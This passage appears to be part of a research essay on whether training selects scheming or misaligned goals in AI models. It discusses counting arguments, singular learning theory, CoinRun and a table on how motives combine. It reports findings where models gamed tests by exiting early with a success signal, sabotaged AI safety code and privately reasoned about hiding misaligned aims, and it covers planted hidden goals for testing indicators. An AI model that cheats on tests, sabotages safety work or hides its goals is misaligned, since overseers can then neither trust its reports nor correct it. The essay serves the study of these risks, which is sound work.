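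Hubinger replies that one should count settings of the weights, or programs, rather than functions. Suppose a network's weights hold 1,000 bits. If a general rule takes 100 bits to write down, the other 900 can take any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings implement the rule. If memorising the training data takes 900 bits, only 2¹⁰⁰ settings do so. This way of counting favours generalisation, so the success of neural networks is not an objection to it. The researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, describing counting and simplicity as two forms of one argument.

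The dispute then depends on how many bits each kind of model needs. If specifying the intended goal takes 50 bits, while a schemer can have any goal but needs 30 extra bits for its reasoning about training, schemers outnumber aligned models by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. If the extra reasoning takes 70 bits, aligned models outnumber schemers by the same factor. Nobody knows the real figures, and even a correct count would leave the outcome uncertain because gradient descent does not draw weight settings at random.

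Belrose and Pope believe that the known biases of neural networks make scheming unlikely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it detects subtle signs that it could succeed. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith agrees that evidence of this kind would matter more than the dispute about counting, but doubts that anyone has yet shown that the bias that prevents overfitting also prevents scheming. A schemer can pursue the same goal inside and outside training, so it is not obviously an irregular solution.

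Belrose and Pope also object to treating a goal as a separate part that training could swap without changing the rest of the agent. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more proposals to choose from, the system would find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It would not start blackmailing the hospital, even though one of its parts explicitly minimises lawsuit risk. An internal objective therefore need not become the goal of the whole system. But people sometimes represent a goal explicitly and plan towards it, so the example does not rule out a capable agent doing the same.

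### When a simpler, less accurate solution wins

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer a more exact account of simplicity. They use singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers models such as neural networks, in which many weight settings can give the same outputs. Let solution u be simple and v complex. After n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is approximately

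n(ℓᵥ − ℓᵤ) + (λᵥ − λᵤ) ln n

Here ℓ is a solution's average loss, and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower when more of the nearby weight settings work almost as well. If v fits the data better, the first term favours v and grows in proportion to n, while the second favours the simpler solution, u, but grows only logarithmically. Together, the terms favour u at first and v once there is enough data.

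If v has an average loss 0.01 lower than the simple solution and a learning coefficient 10 higher, the simple solution is more probable up to about 9,100 examples. If the difference in loss is 0.001, it remains more probable up to about 117,000. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that training could settle on a simplified version of what its designers wanted, even when the data make the intended behaviour uniquely best.

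When the two solutions tie exactly, the first term disappears and more data of the same kind never shifts the odds toward v. If the learning coefficients differ by 0.5, the odds in favour of u are about 100 to 1 after 10,000 examples and 1,000 to 1 after a million. A few examples on which the solutions disagree affect the odds far more than many on which they agree.

The formula describes a Bayesian learner, not gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers, trained on regression problems, first approached a simple general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. Gradient descent followed the order that the formula predicts, though here the simple solution was the one that generalised. They also call reinforcement learning a further challenge, because the agent's actions determine which data it learns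 from. The formula leaves out, for example, how slowly the probability of a rare action grows under a softmax policy.

### CoinRun and the agents that followed

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent became the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them towards the wrong goal. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another of their environments, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so almost every key opened a chest, and an agent that valued keys for their own sake would do well. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, the agents often collected more than they could use.

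CoinRun supports both sides of the counting dispute. The agent learned something other than what its designers intended, in a case where the reward did not distinguish the two. But moving the coin in a small share of the levels corrected most of the error. In the Bayesian formula, this change turned a tie into a small difference in loss. One participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay notes that astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted the altered levels, and training produced none of them.

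These results provide little evidence about scheming, because such small agents understand nothing about their own training. Hubinger uses CoinRun as an example of an error that varied training would remove. He is concerned instead with models that would pass every test for such errors because they had worked out its purpose.

The evidence that the agents had goals is also limited. A policy of moving right and avoiding obstacles would produce the CoinRun agent's behaviour without representing the end of the level. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments add to the doubt, because an observer who tested only one of their agents might have mistaken an effect of its random seed for a firm goal.

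### Reward hacking that spread to other behaviour

The nearest evidence from a large language model comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) continued a model's pretraining on data that included documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing tasks it could pass by cheating. One such cheat ends the test program early with a signal that reports success.

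The model's scores worsened on every test of wider misbehaviour at the point in training when it learned to cheat, although no reward had encouraged that wider misbehaviour. When the researchers gave the model work on an AI safety codebase, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about hiding misaligned aims. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted as an agent.

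The researchers repeated the training with a short instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This bears directly on the argument from reward to goals, because the reward function and the rewarded behaviour were the same in both runs, yet the two models behaved very differently elsewhere. A model that cheats because it is permitted to and one that cheats as a general disposition earn the same reward, and the instruction changed which of them training strengthened.

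The usual explanation is that pretraining text links cheating with other bad conduct, so strengthening cheating also strengthens the rest unless the context breaks the link. This effect comes from shared parameters and the starting policy. It does not require the kind of amplification that plain softmax produces between tied actions, and the experiment did not test for that amplification. The researchers also gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks that allowed them, so the percentages do not estimate how often ordinary training would go wrong.

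### Narrow and broad misalignment

Experiments with supervised training have examined more closely why misbehaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. As in Anthropic's comparison, training on the same outputs in a different context led to different behaviour elsewhere.

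Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asked why a model does not learn to misbehave only on the training topic. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, again with supervised training. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine fits those data too, but ordinary training did not produce one. To get one, the researchers had to add a KL penalty that kept the model's answers on other topics close to the original model's.

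Of the two solutions, the broad one achieved a lower loss for weight changes of the same size, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back towards broad misalignment. This resembles the maximum-margin theorem, in which gradient descent favours the direction that achieves the largest margin for a given weight length. It also fits Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' account, since a solution that survives disturbance has many nearby solutions that also have low loss.

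This is the most direct measurement available of one generalisation being easier to learn than another. It is less clear whether the result applies to policy gradients, because they tend to keep a model closer to its starting policy than supervised training does. Repeating the comparison using policy gradient training that rewards bad medical advice would show whether the same preference appears.

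### From actions to motives

The softmax proofs for tied actions apply to motives if each motive has its own adjustable weight, produces fixed behaviour and takes full control whenever it is active. Geodesic's simulation of motives assumes these conditions, and the experiment with the Alice and Bob personas came close to creating them. In ordinary models, several motives might instead contribute to the same choice.

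Suppose two motives both favour the rewarded action, and the log-odds of taking it are u + v, where u and v are the motives' contributions. At the start, u is 0.8 and v is 0.2. Training with exact gradients and small steps raises u + v from 1 to 5. In a new situation where the motives conflict, the log-odds of following the stronger one are u − v, so before training the agent follows it with a probability of 65%.

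| How the network forms each contribution | Stronger motive's share of the total after training | Probability of following it in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | 56% | 65% |
| Product of two equal weights | 80% | 95% |
| Product of three equal weights | 90% | 98% |

With one weight each, both contributions increase by the same amount, so the stronger motive's share falls from 80% to 56% and behaviour in a conflict does not change. With two weights each, the contributions grow in proportion to their size, so the shares stay the same. With three, the stronger motive's share increases. All three networks start with the same policy and earn the same reward whenever their total contributions are equal.

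A bias towards the more likely of two tied actions therefore does not imply a bias towards the stronger of two motives. To draw that conclusion, we would need evidence about how a network combines motives, which its behaviour in training cannot provide because both motives favour the same action there. Researchers could look for this evidence by giving a network two motives of known strength, training it on cases where they agree, and then testing it on cases where they conflict.

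### Comparing the possible levers

Developers could try to influence which goal training selects through the data, the reward, the starting policy or the parameterisation. Varying the data has the clearest experimental support, which comes from CoinRun. Varying the data works when developers can think of a situation that separates the intended goal from the unintended one. It fails against a schemer that recognises the situation and behaves well in it.

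A better reward removes a tie between two behaviours by scoring the unwanted one lower. In Anthropic's study, preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. But a reward based on observed behaviour cannot distinguish between two motives that produce identical behaviour, and a reward that misses some of the cheating may favour the forms that are hardest to detect.

The proofs about the starting policy are strong, but the evidence from large models is mixed. OpenAI's early training on documents about aligned AI had little effect in agentic tests, whereas in Anthropic's experiments a short instruction greatly reduced the spread of misbehaviour. The instruction worked during reinforcement learning, by changing the context in which the model cheated, so its success does not show that habits from earlier training will last.

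Parameterisation has the best theory, but the least evidence about how it affects an agent's goals. Comparisons of adapters with full training under reinforcement learning have measured maths scores and the size of policy changes, not goals. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that supervised training produced broad misalignment both with full fine-tuning and with a single rank-1 adapter. At least in that setting, restricting the number of trainable weights did not confine the bad behaviour to its original topic.

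### What the UK agenda lists as unanswered

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats most of these questions as open. Its questions include which choices of optimiser and architecture most strongly favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and how much a model's generalisation depends on its random starting weights. It lists both among the problems on which some work exists, most of it on supervised learning.

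AISI separately lists several questions about reinforcement learning on which it knows of no prior work. One is where training tends to end up when the policy keeps changing the data it learns from, and whether theories of supervised learning can be extended to that case. Razin and colleagues' analysis of linear control answers a small part of this question, for controllers with no hidden layers. Another is whether training passes through distinct phases with different internal objectives, and what developers would have to record during a run to detect those phases afterwards.

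The agenda also includes developing a "deceptive-goal indicator", a statistic that would show whether a model is concealing an objective different from the training objective. To test such an indicator, researchers would need models with known hidden goals. The easiest way to get these models is to plant the goals by supervised training, but an indicator that works on them might still miss a goal that arose through reinforcement learning.
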